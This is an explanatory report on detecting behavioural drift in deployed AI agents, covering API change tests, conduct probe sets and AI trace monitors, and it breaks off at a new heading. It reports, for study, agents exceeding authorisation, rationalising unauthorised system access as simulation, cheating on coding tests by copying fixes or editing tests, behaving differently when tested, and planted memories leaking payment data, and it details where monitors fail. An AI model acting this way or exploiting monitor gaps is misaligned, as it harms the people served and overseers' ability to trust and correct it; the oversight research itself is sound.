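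OpenAI had labelled its March and June versions as different models. Providers also change what they serve without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that the name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied. They also collected 69,600 observations of the fingerprint that OpenAI attaches to its responses to identify the configuration behind them. Over two months, none of six model names, including those with a date in them, kept a fingerprint stable enough to identify one system.

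An operator who wants to know whether the model has changed therefore has to test it, and recent methods make this cheap. One of them uses the probabilities behind the model's words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as follows:

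1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this several times.
2. Average the log probability of each token that appears, then do the same for a later batch of requests.
3. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all tokens.
4. Mix the two batches, split them at random and recalculate the difference, many times over. If the random splits rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

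The prompt has to be repeated because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size and mix of each batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Even a prompt as uninformative as the letter "x" can reveal a change, because most changes to a model alter all its weights a little and so affect its response to almost any prompt.

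Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Given a changed and an unchanged model, it scored the changed one higher 91.5% of the time. The figure was 87.8% for repeating 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for comparing longer passages of text. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents with the single letter and $332 with the algebra questions.

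Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or nearly one per endpoint per year. All but three involved models whose weights anyone can download, which customers might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four providers whose responses the researchers describe, two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

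The count probably leaves out some changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers compared each day with the day before and flagged only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation, so a slow change could pass unnoticed. The method also depends on providers returning log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

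Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the text of the answer. They look for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. The test relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses. If one token's score exceeds the other's by *d*, and the temperature is *T*, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

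P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

When the two tokens are tied, *d* is 0 and each appears half the time. If a small update moves *d* to 0.01, then at a temperature of 0.001 the leading token's probability jumps from 50% to 99.995%, and an operator who used to see both answers will almost always see the same one. If *d* had started at 1, the same update would have had no visible effect. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit if two tokens are tied and disappears if one is ahead.

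Border inputs are easy to find. The researchers sent random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints they tested. The later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that rely on text alone.

A changed model may have its ties in different places, so the operator may have to search again after each change. To avoid this, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use one fixed set of prompts for every model. They collect 800 short answers and convert each into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt they then calculate the energy distance between the old answers and the new ones:

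energy distance = 2 × (average distance from an old answer to a new one) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

If the model hasn't changed, the old and new answers differ from each other about as much as the answers within each set do, so the result is close to zero. The researchers add up the distances for all prompts and use random reshuffling, as above, to work out how often chance would produce a total that large.

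In controlled trials, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small temperature change, from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, the researchers monitored the model Kimi K2 at several providers. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint found a change.

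### Checking continuously with e-values

Someone who tests a model every few hours will eventually get a false alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, an unchanged model fails one check in 20. After 14 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%, and after 100 it is over 99%. An operator could set a much stricter level, but would have to decide in advance how many checks to run.

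Leshin and colleagues deal with this by using e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the model hasn't changed. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet that the model has changed. The office starts with one dollar and bets everything it has at each check, so its capital is multiplied by each e-value. If the model is unchanged, these bets are at best fair, and the office's capital can't average more than a dollar, whatever rule it uses to decide when to stop.

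It follows that the capital has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the office could plan to stop at $20, and its average capital would be more than a dollar. In symbols, with M(*t*) as the product of the first *t* e-values and α as the false alarm rate the office will accept:

P( M(*t*) ≥ 1/α at any time *t* ) ≤ α

The chance of a false alarm stays below 5% across the whole series of checks, however long it runs. This holds even if the office looks at the result every hour, adds checks when something seems odd and stops whenever it likes.

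One standard way to turn an ordinary p-value into an e-value is 1 / (2√*p*). A p-value of 0.01 gives 5, so two in a row turn $1 into $25 and trigger the alarm. A p-value of 0.64 gives 0.625, which reduces the capital. The method's main drawback is that each check of an unchanged model typically loses about 18% of the capital with this formula. After 20 checks, the original dollar is down to two cents, and a real change takes longer to detect. A CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting to zero, but it will always produce a false alarm eventually.

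The guarantee also requires each bet to be fair given the earlier results. An unusual baseline sample would bias every later bet towards "changed". As with a CUSUM, the remedy is a large baseline sample.

### A probe set for conduct

None of these methods can show whether a change matters to the people an agent deals with. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. An applicant might never notice such a change. The methods can also miss a change that matters. If a manager at the office rewrites the agent's instructions, a test that sends "x" directly to the provider's model won't detect the change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to decide when to run a more expensive one, and for ethical drift the more expensive test has to include questions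 about conduct.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how to build such a test. One part checks whether a model turns down chances to gain more access or influence than its task needs, and another checks whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each part has 30 questions in six wordings, since a model's answer to a moral question can depend on its phrasing. Each question must have a right answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute. If the answer depends on who is in charge, the setting has to establish who that is, because a user can claim authority without having it. The office could write similar questions, such as one in which a supervisor's email asks the agent to grant less help before the end of the month.

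Kaplan's main complaint about existing tests is that researchers report a rate without saying how much it varies when nothing has changed. He put every question to every model twice. On the questions about access and influence, the two rounds typically differed by about three percentage points. With 30 questions, the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time was about three points for a model that nearly always answered well, and between 6.5 and 11 points for less consistent models. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better grader would hardly help, because most of the noise comes from the tested models.

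Kaplan then caused drift on purpose. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. He tested each copy with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The table shows, in percentage points, how the share of good answers about access and influence changed compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

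| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged with reasoning on but was 30 points worse with it off. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. If an office tests its agent at full reasoning and later reduces the reasoning, drift that the tests missed could appear. Kaplan deliberately altered these small models, and larger ones may differ, but testing with reasoning both on and off costs little.

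Developers can also run a new test on their old models to see how behaviour has changed across versions. Anthropic did this in 2026 after finding that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

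Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios that tempt a model to reason this way, kept them out of training, and ran each one five times on every model. An AI grader scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, while the two newest, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged 1.7 and 1.6. The improvement wasn't steady, as Mythos Preview scored about 2.4 and its successor, Mythos 5, scored about 4.

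The overall fall is large, and Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning when it trained these models, so it wasn't training them to do well on this measure. But the choice of scenarios may exaggerate the fall. Anthropic built them to draw biased reasoning out of Mythos 5 and other existing models, so they may miss different weaknesses in a newer model.

Anthropic's account also includes an example of a test that was too noisy. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that included impossible ones, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other didn't get this practice and scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it, but now regards leaving out that training as a mistake. A larger test might have shown that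 the gap was real, which is why Kaplan wants every report of "no change" to include how large a change the test could have missed.

### Memory, long sessions and other agents

Critics object that probe sets usually test a fresh copy of the model. The agent that decides applications in June has months of notes, works through long cases and may exchange messages with other agents. If any of these caused the drift, a fresh copy can still answer every probe as the model did at approval.

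Memory is the easiest of these to include in the test. The office could follow Al-Tawaha and colleagues by freezing a copy of its agent's memory every week and running the probe set on the copy, as long as the invented cases never get into the live agent's notes.

If the answers have changed, the office then has to find out which note is responsible. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by replaying the agent's work from just before an action, once with the retrieved notes unchanged and once with one of them neutralised. If only the unchanged run ends in a violation, the neutralised note contributed to it. Reading the notes is a poor substitute for this test, as the paper's example of an agent that books flights shows. The most suspicious-looking note is harmless, while a routine one leads the agent to send the customer's payment details to an attacker.

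Replaying every memory takes too long for live use, so Pan and colleagues trained a small model to predict the results. It beat leading general-purpose models at the task. But on the hardest of three benchmarks, where about 4% of memories caused drift, it caught only 55% of the harmful memories at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Roughly four flags in five would therefore be false. Even so, rewriting the flagged memories cut the success rate of planted instructions from 47% to 5% in one set of tests.

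These experiments concern memories that an attacker planted. An office is more likely to face hundreds of ordinary notes that each push the agent slightly in the same direction, such as records of denials that nobody appealed. Pan and colleagues neutralise one memory at a time and acknowledge that this doesn't capture how several interact, so their method might flag none of these notes.

An agent may also behave well early in a long session and overstep later. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that an agent can complete within its permissions but that offer a tempting unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent that only has to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, even though at least one model completed 86% of the tasks without overstepping.

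The timing of these violations matters for probe design. When agents collected too much data, they mostly did so in the first half of a run. In the second half, agents tended to go beyond their assigned task or carry on after they should have stopped. A probe with one question and one answer would end before either could happen.

"Drift" here means overstepping within a single session, and Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke it, so their rates don't apply to everyday work. They didn't measure change over weeks, but their results suggest that an operator could do so by giving the same tasks to each new version and comparing the rates, because each model's rate varied by less than two percentage points between repeated runs. The objection therefore applies to short probes, and an operator with the money for longer ones can largely answer it.

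Other agents are harder to include. Cao and colleagues tested single agents, each working for one user. They acknowledge that delegated sub-agents, shared memory and trust between agents add risks that their tasks don't measure. Anthropic is adapting its own tests to include settings with several agents.

An agent that passes every test on its own might still behave differently after a week of working with other agents that skip steps. If the benefits office used one agent to check documents and another to make decisions, it could test for this by adding a bad example to some probes, such as a note showing that the first agent skipped a check and nobody objected. But testers would have to think of each bad example in advance, and real agents may pick up habits that no tester imagined.

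### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic warns that models may behave better when they know they are being tested, which would make the results of any probe set too reassuring. In its cybersecurity replications, however, the effect seemed to go the other way. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had treated some part of the situation as fake. So an operator can't assume that test results are biased in a known direction.

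If a model's suspicion that it is being tested always affected its answers in the same way, the effect would largely cancel out when the operator compared two versions. The comparison fails when a new version recognises tests more often than the old one, because its answers can then change while its conduct towards real people stays the same, or stay the same while that conduct gets worse. Kaplan looked for this problem by having AI judges rate how much each question resembled a test. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, but he doesn't rule out that suspicion had an effect.

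Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could also recognise monitoring requests and answer only those consistently, although customers who discovered this would have good reason to leave. The best precaution against both problems is to make probes look like ordinary work. The office could take real past applications, change the names and details, and send them through the usual channel among the week's 10,000 requests, blocking the final step so that no letter or payment goes out.

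## The case for having AI models read the traces

An agent can reach the same decision in a good way or a bad way. Suppose the office's agent correctly denies a request for rent help after looking up the applicant's income in the tax register. Three months later it correctly denies an identical request, but this time it guesses the income from the applicant's address instead of checking the register. The denial rate and the answers to the probe set are unchanged, yet the next applicant from that street may be much poorer. Somebody has to look at the tool calls and written reasoning in the trace to notice the change.

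People can't read every trace. Reading 10,000 traces a week at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours, or about 45 full-time caseworkers. Traces of longer tasks take even more time to read. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) collected 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting hacking tasks, many of them as long as a novel. AISI usually reports the share of tasks that an agent solves, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes behavior that this figure doesn't show. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and several gave up on difficult tasks, saying they couldn't solve them with the information provided.

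AI models can read traces cheaply. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) had five AI models judge 5,219 agent traces, at an estimated 0.02 to 1.5 cents per judgement. At those prices, having every trace read would cost the office $2 to $150 a week. Some developers already work at a much larger scale. OpenAI uses AI models to monitor its coding agents, and Anthropic has searched 481 million traces. It is harder to find out whether a monitor's flags are right and what it has missed.

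### From a question to a tested monitor

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure for building and testing a monitor, which they call a scanner. They come from AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation group METR and several other institutions. At the benefits office, their seven steps might go as follows:

1. Define the purpose. The office wants to know whether its agent has become less willing to help people complete their applications.
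2. Prepare the traces. Staff put them in a database that they can search by date, model version and outcome, and remove incomplete runs and personal details that the analysis doesn't need.
3. Read some by hand. The sample should include short and long traces, cases near the threshold for a grant, and extra cases from small groups.
4. Turn the question into signals that someone could point to in a trace, such as a denial that cites a missing document.
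5. Build the scanner, trying it on ten traces before running it on thousands.
6. Validate it by comparing its answers with labels from people.
7. Use the results, either to send individual cases to staff or to count how often the behaviour occurs.

In practice, people go back and forth between these steps. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with a model that scored unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking tasks. They read some transcripts, found that the model sometimes refused to continue, and searched the rest for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others worded differently. They then had an AI model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early runs, this second model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote its instructions.

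On 400 labelled samples, the monitor chose the right category 99.0% of the time. The comparison also revealed agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. The researchers therefore widened their definition of an indirect refusal and ran the monitor again. The accuracy is impressive, but a refusal is fairly easy to recognise, and one researcher's labels were enough to set the right answers. For a question such as whether a letter was disrespectful, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters, who ideally don't see the monitor's answers first.

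Their examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. A scanner in Scout can be as simple as a question and a type of answer. One example in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* asks whether the assistant refused the user's request and requires a yes or no. The office could write this one:

> Did the agent deny this application because a document was missing, without first asking the applicant for it or referring the case to staff? Answer yes only if the letter or the written reasoning gives the missing document as a reason for the denial. Answer no if the agent asked for the document and the deadline passed. Quote the relevant lines, explain your reasoning, and then answer yes or no.

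The details follow the advice of Dubois and colleagues. The question defines both answers, and it requires quotations because monitors sometimes report things that aren't in the trace. The explanation comes before the verdict, which makes confusion easier to spot. The office should also give the monitor the list of required documents, since the trace may not include it.

Asking an AI monitor about one problem at a time is safer than asking it to list everything wrong with a trace. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted two rule violations in each trace and asked AI models to audit it. Depending on the model and task, the auditors reported exactly one of the two in 62% to 100% of cases, and both in no more than 33%. An office that relied on such a list might fix one problem and miss the other.

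Validation measures a monitor's precision, which is the share of its flags that are real problems, and its recall, which is the share of real problems that it flags. Scout calculates both from a set of labelled traces, as Meridian Labs' *Workflow* explains. Precision is easy to estimate because staff only have to read the flagged traces. To estimate recall, they also have to find bad traces that the monitor missed, so Dubois and colleagues recommend checking some unflagged traces.

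A random check of this kind reveals very little about rare problems. If a caseworker reads 400 unflagged traces and finds nothing wrong, as many as 0.75% of such traces could still be bad, or about 75 missed cases a week. This estimate uses a common rule that divides three by the sample size to get a 95% upper limit. The office would do better to test the monitor on cases it already knows are bad, such as denials overturned on appeal, and on bad cases it invents.

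AISI took this approach when it built a monitor to find agents cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating they had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound and still reviews transcripts manually. Fifty known cases would give the office a rough estimate of its own monitor's recall, the share of cases it catches. If the monitor caught 40 of them, its measured recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 89%. This estimate may be too high, because the cases people have already found are probably easier to spot than the rest.

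### Formal rules and cheap filters

Some checks don't need an AI model. Whether the agent opened the tax register before denying an application depends only on the order of its tool calls, and an ordinary program can check that in exactly the same way every time. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, provide a language for writing such rules. They base it on linear temporal logic, which deals with statements about what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. With G for "at every point in the trace" and F for "at that point or later", the office could write:

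G( document missing → F document requested )

The agent must eventually ask for any missing document. An agent that denied the application and asked for the payslip afterwards would satisfy this rule, so the office also needs a rule that forbids a denial until the agent has asked.

Each rule has a weight, and a trace's compliance score is:

C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

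If the rule about asking has a weight of 1 and the rule about order has a weight of 3, a trace that breaks only the rule about order scores 0.25. The office could chart the average score each week alongside its denial rate.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, using simple arithmetic tools so that the correct steps and answers were known. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its steps. Qwen3-Next-80B followed procedures better, with an average compliance score of 0.87 against DeepSeek's 0.74, but only 43% of its answers were right. An operator who checked only the answers would have preferred DeepSeek, even though it skipped or reordered steps more often.

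Rules can also check whether an agent has evidence for what it writes. In another experiment, agents answered questions about software projects, and a rule required every name and number in the answer to appear in something the agent had looked up. With the ordinary prompt, the two larger models gave correct answers about half the time, but none of those answers fully met the rule. The benefits office could apply the same rule to the income figures in its letters. It would have to treat refusals separately, because an answer with no names or numbers passes automatically.

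The main drawback is that someone who knows the benefits system has to write the rules, and a mistake in one affects every score that depends on it. Many ethical questions are also hard to write as rules. A program can detect that the agent opened a bank statement, but not whether this family's case justified it.

A two-stage design handles some of these cases. A program picks out traces that might contain the problem, and an AI model reads only those. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this design on 252,557 sessions with two deployed agents, one for coding and one for general tasks. The aim was to turn bad behaviour in real traces into tests for other models, but the search method would also suit an auditor. On average, for each behaviour that became a test, the programs made about 128,000 session scans and passed 706 candidates to a small language model.

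Min and colleagues compared three methods of finding sessions with each of three behaviours, using the same token budget for each method. With 10 million tokens, the two-stage method confirmed an average of 57 sessions with the behaviour, compared with 37 for a keyword search followed by the same confirmation and 17 for direct reading by the small model. Two people then independently checked 100 of the cases the system had selected, across many behaviours, and both found the behaviour in 84.

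These results are good evidence that the design finds more cases for the money and that most of them are real. They don't establish its recall, because nobody read all the sessions to count what the filters had missed. The model can't recover bad traces that the program misses, and it may miss others itself. If the program picks out 90% of the bad traces and the model recognises 90% of those, the combined recall is 81%. The method also works only when bad traces contain some sign that a program can detect. At the office, a filter could find denials with a missing document and no outgoing request, but it could not easily find letters with a contemptuous tone.

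### Searching without naming a behaviour

All these methods require someone to describe the problem beforehand, and an AI monitor may miss one that nobody has described. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from a coding test. Some agents ran a command that displays a project's history, found the official fix there, and copied it. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to assess one of these actions, it judged the command a routine step. It identified the cheating only after they gave it a report of the problem.

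Hodoscope, their tool, instead helps people find what one group of traces contains that another doesn't. For the benefits office, the groups could be traces from March, when it approved the agent, and traces from June. The tool works as follows:

1. Split each trace into individual actions, such as a search or a letter.
2. Have a language model summarise what each action did and why, leaving out details specific to the case. "Opened a bank statement to check income" would describe thousands of actions.
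3. Convert each summary into a vector, then plot them all as points on a flat map, with similar summaries close together.
4. Estimate how densely each group's points cover every part of the map, and subtract one density from the other.
5. Have a person read actions from the areas where one group is much denser.

With two groups, the value at a point *p* on the map is:

Δ(*p*) = density of June actions at *p* − density of March actions at *p*

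If the agent has started opening full bank statements, many June actions will cluster where there were few in March, and Δ will be high there. To suggest which actions to read, Hodoscope multiplies a weight based on Δ by the distance from the nearest action already on the list. Without the distance, a reviewer would keep reading near-identical actions.

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed problem. They tried the tool on three sets of coding traces, using strict rules to decide which actions counted:

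| Traces | Problem | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 on Commit0 | Recovered the original code from the project's history | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench | Changed the tests to pass unsolvable tasks | 4 | 91 |
| iQuest-Coder on SWE-bench | Found the future fix in the project's history | 3 | 29 |

The Commit0 problem was new. After the test's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

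The figures assume that the reviewer is looking at the right group. That is reasonable for an office comparing June with March, but someone comparing ten models would have to search each one. The figures also measure the effort needed to find one problem, rather than the share of problems found. A few letters that disclose medical details to landlords probably wouldn't form a visible cluster, and unfairness that was just as common in March would hardly stand out. Many differences will be harmless, such as those caused by a new form, so a person has to decide what each one means.

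Once a person has found a problem this way, they can add examples of it to an AI monitor's instructions, but this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating and measured how much cheating each monitor caught when it flagged 5% of honest traces. GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular tricks. Dubois and colleagues recommend including examples, so an office that follows their advice should test the monitor with and without the examples.

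Some patterns appear only across many actions or traces. For example, no single letter could show that letters to Spanish-speaking applicants mention the right to appeal less often than other letters. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that looks for such patterns. Scout agents read a small sample of traces and propose patterns. Investigator agents each test one proposed pattern against the full collection and mark it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The final report gives the frequency of each confirmed pattern and cites the traces that support it.

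In one collection of exam answers, the system reported that 94 of the 112 incorrect answers that used Python had code that ran without errors but modelled the wrong problem. To test whether such reports are useful, Manglik and colleagues gave them to experts trying to improve an agent. The agent's performance rose by 30.4 percentage points with these reports and by 16.2 with those from the best rival system.

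This is better evidence than a language model's opinion of the reports, but it concerns task performance, where an operator often knows which runs failed. A benefits office won't know which denials were wrong, so it would have to compare groups or periods instead. Separating scouts from investigators would still help, because a striking pattern in 50 traces often disappears in 10,000.

### Recall, precision and rare problems

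Suppose 50 of the office's 10,000 weekly traces contain a serious problem, and a monitor catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 40 bad traces and about 100 harmless ones. The table compares this with a monitor that catches only 20% of the bad traces.

| Each week | Recall 80% | Recall 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad traces caught | 40 | 10 |
| Bad traces missed | 10 | 40 |
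| Harmless traces flagged | About 100 | About 100 |
| Precision | 29% | 9% |
| Reading time at ten minutes per flag | 23 hours | 18 hours |

Most flags are false in both cases, even though the monitor is right about 99% of harmless traces, because harmless traces are far more common. With the better monitor, this is tolerable because a caseworker working less than full time can find 40 bad decisions a week. With the worse one, the caseworker spends almost as long finding ten, and might reasonably conclude that there are few problems.

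Low recall also makes drift harder to detect. If the number of bad traces doubles to 100, the better monitor's weekly flags rise from about 140 to 179, an increase of more than three standard errors. The worse monitor's flags rise from about 110 to 119, which could easily be chance.

Both kinds of performance occur in practice, sometimes with the same model. In Wang and Gao's comparison, GLM-5.2 caught 88% of unsafe traces in a collection called R-Judge and, on my calculation from their figures,

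 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe ones. In MCPHunt, which tests whether agents carry sensitive data into places where it doesn't belong, it caught only 31% and wrongly flagged about 2%. At the office, the first set of rates would mean 44 bad traces caught each week, and the second 16.

Published figures can also overstate how precise a monitor will be in use. GLM-5.2's precision was 99% on R-Judge, where more than half of the traces were unsafe. With the same error rates and only 50 unsafe traces in 10,000, a little over a third of its flags would be correct. Operators should therefore ask how often a monitor flags harmless traces and calculate its precision for their own traces.

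The cheapest model in the comparison, JEV, returns scores without explanations. It caught 69% of the unsafe traces in MCPHunt but also flagged about one safe trace in six, which would be far too many for the office's staff to read. Wang and Gao suggest using JEV as a first screen and having a slower, more precise model review what it flags.

### A monitor that caught one problem in five

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an AI monitor with a thorough human review. The study used an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, in English and Mandarin. The agent tracks a customer's cart and dietary needs, and is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it. A program played the customers in 34 kinds of situation, sending five to nine messages in each conversation.

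An AI judge scored every conversation on whether the agent had understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its service. The judge could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate then passed or failed the conversation. For comparison, an analyst read the full conversations and tool calls, and recorded a pattern only if the same problem recurred.

In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine patterns the analyst found, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the human review confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing. Zhang and colleagues put the overall recall at about 18%, which they treat as a rough estimate because the things counted differed between batches.

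The monitor did worst on problems that a reader could recognise only by comparing several messages:

| Defect | What a reader has to compare | How often the judge caught it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented statistic, or a reply in the wrong language | Nothing beyond one reply | Sometimes |
| A wrong price or total | The reply and the cart | Rarely |
| An item in the cart that the customer didn't order | Several messages | Rarely |
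| An order placed without confirmation, or blocked despite it | Several messages | Very rarely |
| A handover to staff that stays active after the customer cancels it | The whole conversation | Almost never |
| Confusion about which offer the customer is accepting | The whole conversation | Almost never |

In one conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asked to confirm the order. A safe agent would have checked the cart for dairy first, but the judge recorded the case under brand voice. The benefits office could face a worse case, in which an applicant mentions in her first message that she has left a violent partner and the agent later posts a letter to their shared address. The letter would look normal to a monitor that read nothing else.

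The judge had often detected that something was wrong. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about confirmations or the cart. It had no category for such problems, and scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the notes caused a conversation to fail, because the gate did not use the judge's output. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The one-in-five figure therefore reflects a badly connected system more than a language model's ability to detect problems.

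The judge might not have done well even if someone had connected it to the gate. It wrote notes on 57% of the conversations. When two people independently labelled a sample of 80, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. Unless the samples were very different or both people missed many defects, many of the judge's notes were probably false alarms. The people were fallible too, and agreed on only eight of the defects.

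Other monitors may have much higher recall. The study tested one agent with one judge, the simulated customers produced an unusual number of difficult situations, and the count of 23 defects relied mainly on a single analyst. But the study shows that an operator can run an AI monitor on every conversation, see a failure rate of zero, and still have serious problems.

Zhang and colleagues discuss a standard correction for an imperfect test, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It can be written as:

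true share of bad traces = (share flagged − false flag rate) ÷ (recall − false flag rate)

With 80% recall and 1% false flags, the office's monitor flags 1.395% of traces. The formula then gives 0.395% ÷ 79%, or 0.5%, which matches the true rate of 50 in 10,000. But if a monitor flags nothing, the formula can't recover the problems it missed, and the office needs evidence from people before it can conclude anything.

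### Several monitors, local tests and fresh labels

Advocates of AI monitors reply that these are faults in particular designs. Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge a record of what changed between messages, adding the missing categories, and making the gate act on them. They haven't tested these changes, but they expect the new categories alone to help the judge label problems more than to help it find more of the problems that span several messages.

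Another option is to use several monitors. If two monitors each catch 60% of bad traces and their mistakes are independent, together they will catch 84%, because both will miss only 40% × 40% = 16%. False flags will also rise, to roughly 2% if each monitor wrongly flags 1%. If both make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that pooling a judge's repeated answers helps little when the errors are correlated. The office would probably gain more by combining different methods, such as a formal rule for the order of steps and an AI model for the wording of letters. Dubois and colleagues suggest having a person review cases where the methods disagree.

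The office should also test any monitor on the office's own traces, because recall can vary widely between collections. GLM-5.2's was 88% on one and 31% on another. A test on last year's traces may not be enough because of what *PromptOps* calls judge drift, in which a monitor that hasn't changed can agree less with people once users, policies or the mix of cases have changed.

*PromptOps* (2026) also points out that rewriting a monitor's instructions to fix known mistakes can introduce new ones in cases it used to judge correctly. The office therefore needs people to label a fresh sample regularly and recheck old cases after every revision.

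Updating the monitor's own model creates a similar problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared old and new versions of AI models that graded essays. Agreement with human graders changed measurably in four of five comparisons. It rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by more from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. Yang and colleagues found much the same when they compared Qwen3 judges of different sizes. Of the size increases they tested, only the one from the smallest model to the next smallest brought a robust improvement.

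A small change in the monitor can look like drift in the agent. Suppose an update raises the monitor's false flag rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, while the agent stays the same. The monitor will flag about 20 more traces a week. If the office still assumes a rate of 1.0%, the correction formula will give 75 bad traces instead of 50, an apparent increase of 50%.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new version on a fixed set of examples from the operator's own work before it scores anything important. If the new version can no longer tell good cases from bad ones, the operator shouldn't use it. If it ranks the cases differently, the operator should score the old cases again. If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, the operator only needs to adjust the scores. The benefits office can do all this because it has kept its traces. It can run the new monitor on the traces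 from both March and June to compare the agent's behaviour by the same measure.

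## The case for human judgement, and when to call for it

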